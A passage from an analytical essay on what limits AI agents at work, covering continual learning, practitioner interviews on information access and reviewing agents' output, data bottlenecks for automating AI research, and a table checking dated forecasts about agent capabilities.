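Greenblatt also argued that most agents fail before learning on the job becomes important. In June 2025 he noted that they could not match three hours of a software engineer's work, usually because they became confused or managed the work badly. That example is out of date, since METR's time horizons have passed 16 hours. The argument still applies to the Remote Labor Index, where the best agent fails most projects even though each is self-contained. It will weaken as agents get better at such projects.

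Access to information is another possible limit. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about software development. Seven companies used AI in production mainly as an assistant, four gave agents limited tasks such as reviewing code, and one had several agents share a job. In four of the companies, agents had done more in experiments than they did in production.

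The practitioners explained that much of the information an agent needs is scattered across documents and departments, or is written in proprietary languages that its training barely covered. Confidentiality rules also forced some companies to run smaller, less capable models on their own machines. Continual learning would help with some of this, because an agent could gradually pick up a company's language and habits. It would not help with files that company rules bar the agent from accessing.

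Even with more information, companies would still have trouble checking agents' work. Tests can catch faulty code, but they can't establish that the code does what the company intended. One company built a group of agents that assessed the risks of malfunctions, but could not use it for safety work, which requires a tool's limits to be known and documented. All four companies that gave agents limited tasks still had people check the work, and one required two reviewers. These accounts come from practitioners whom the researchers recruited through professional networks, so they don't show how common the problems are.

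Users may also restrict agents because they can't tell what the agents are doing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study from 2025 in which this lack of understanding limited adoption more than the agents' abilities did. It also discusses a proposal to let an agent perform a type of action alone once people have approved enough of its attempts without changes, which one practitioner suggests should be about 95%. Irreversible actions would always require approval. If the other 5% were mistakes, an agent that took 20 such actions a day would make about one mistake daily.

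Data could also be a limit. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes between too little data of a familiar kind, low-quality data, and data that doesn't cover a skill at all. There is plenty of code to learn from, for example, but much less material that demonstrates good research judgement. If reinforcement learning continues to carry over poorly to new tasks, companies may have to record researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of their work. Forethought thinks this could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

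Forethought does not expect the delay to be permanent. It argues that once AI can do AI research, it will invent a learning method that needs no more examples than people do. A network trained on chess transfers poorly to Go, but the same learning method can master both games, so a method developed on digital tasks should work for other jobs too. If 1,000 people in each occupation then recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from in each one. Many firms would refuse to share such data with a company that might also serve their competitors, but Forethought expects exclusive agreements to overcome this in competitive industries.

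The forecast depends on AI automating research while it is still a poor learner. Forethought thinks this is possible because AI systems will be faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable than human researchers. Greenblatt also expects automated research to come before human-level learning efficiency. Patel finds it very implausible that a system that can't learn like a child could discover how to build one that can.

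Anthropic's data don't separate new corrections from repeated ones, so they can't show whether lack of learning matters less than these other limits. If records that did separate them showed that people mostly repeated corrections they had already given the agent, lack of learning would be the main problem.

### How the predictions have fared

Most of the dated predictions are not yet due. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken are researchers at Anthropic whom Patel interviewed.

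| Prediction | Due | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas and Bricken: agents can use a computer reliably, for example to do someone's taxes | End of 2026 | Unlikely, judging by public tests |
| Douglas: developers solve continual learning satisfactorily | 2026 | Not supported by the memory experiments |
| Patel: a leading AI company releases something it calls continual learning | 2026 | Unclear |
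| Amodei: AI can do a remote worker's whole job | 2027–2029 | Not due |
| Patel: even odds that AI can do a small business's taxes from start to finish | 2028 | Not due |
| Patel: even odds that AI learns office work as easily as a person | 2032 | Not due |
| Karpathy: agents can work like employees | About 2035 | Not due |

Patel bet against reliable computer use by the end of 2026. He argued that training attempts would be long and expensive, and that little data existed on how people use computers. He seems to have been right about the date. Even the best published partial score on OSWorld 2.0 implies that the agent left at least a fifth of the tasks unfinished. But partial scores have risen so quickly since June that a forecast of 2028 could prove too cautious. An agent could also do much of the work on a tax return by sending requests directly to other software instead of using the screen.

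Whether any company has released a form of continual learning depends on the definition. Cursor's frequent updates to its coding agent are a form of learning from deployment, though Cursor calls them real-time reinforcement learning. All users share a single model, which is still far from an assistant that learns one employer's preferences.

Karpathy's estimate of a decade can't be tested yet, and he described it as an intuition from about 15 years in the field. His complaints about coding agents are easier to check. He said they had been little help with nanochat, his compact program for building a chatbot, because they kept replacing his unusual methods with standard ones. Since then, Claude has come to write most of Anthropic's merged code, and agents have ported Bun to Rust. The Bun port is consistent with his account, because he had found AI useful for rewriting part of his own program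 in Rust, where he had a working version to copy and tests to check the result. The agents that translated Bun had both. A better test would give current agents a program as unusual as nanochat and count how often its author had to correct them.
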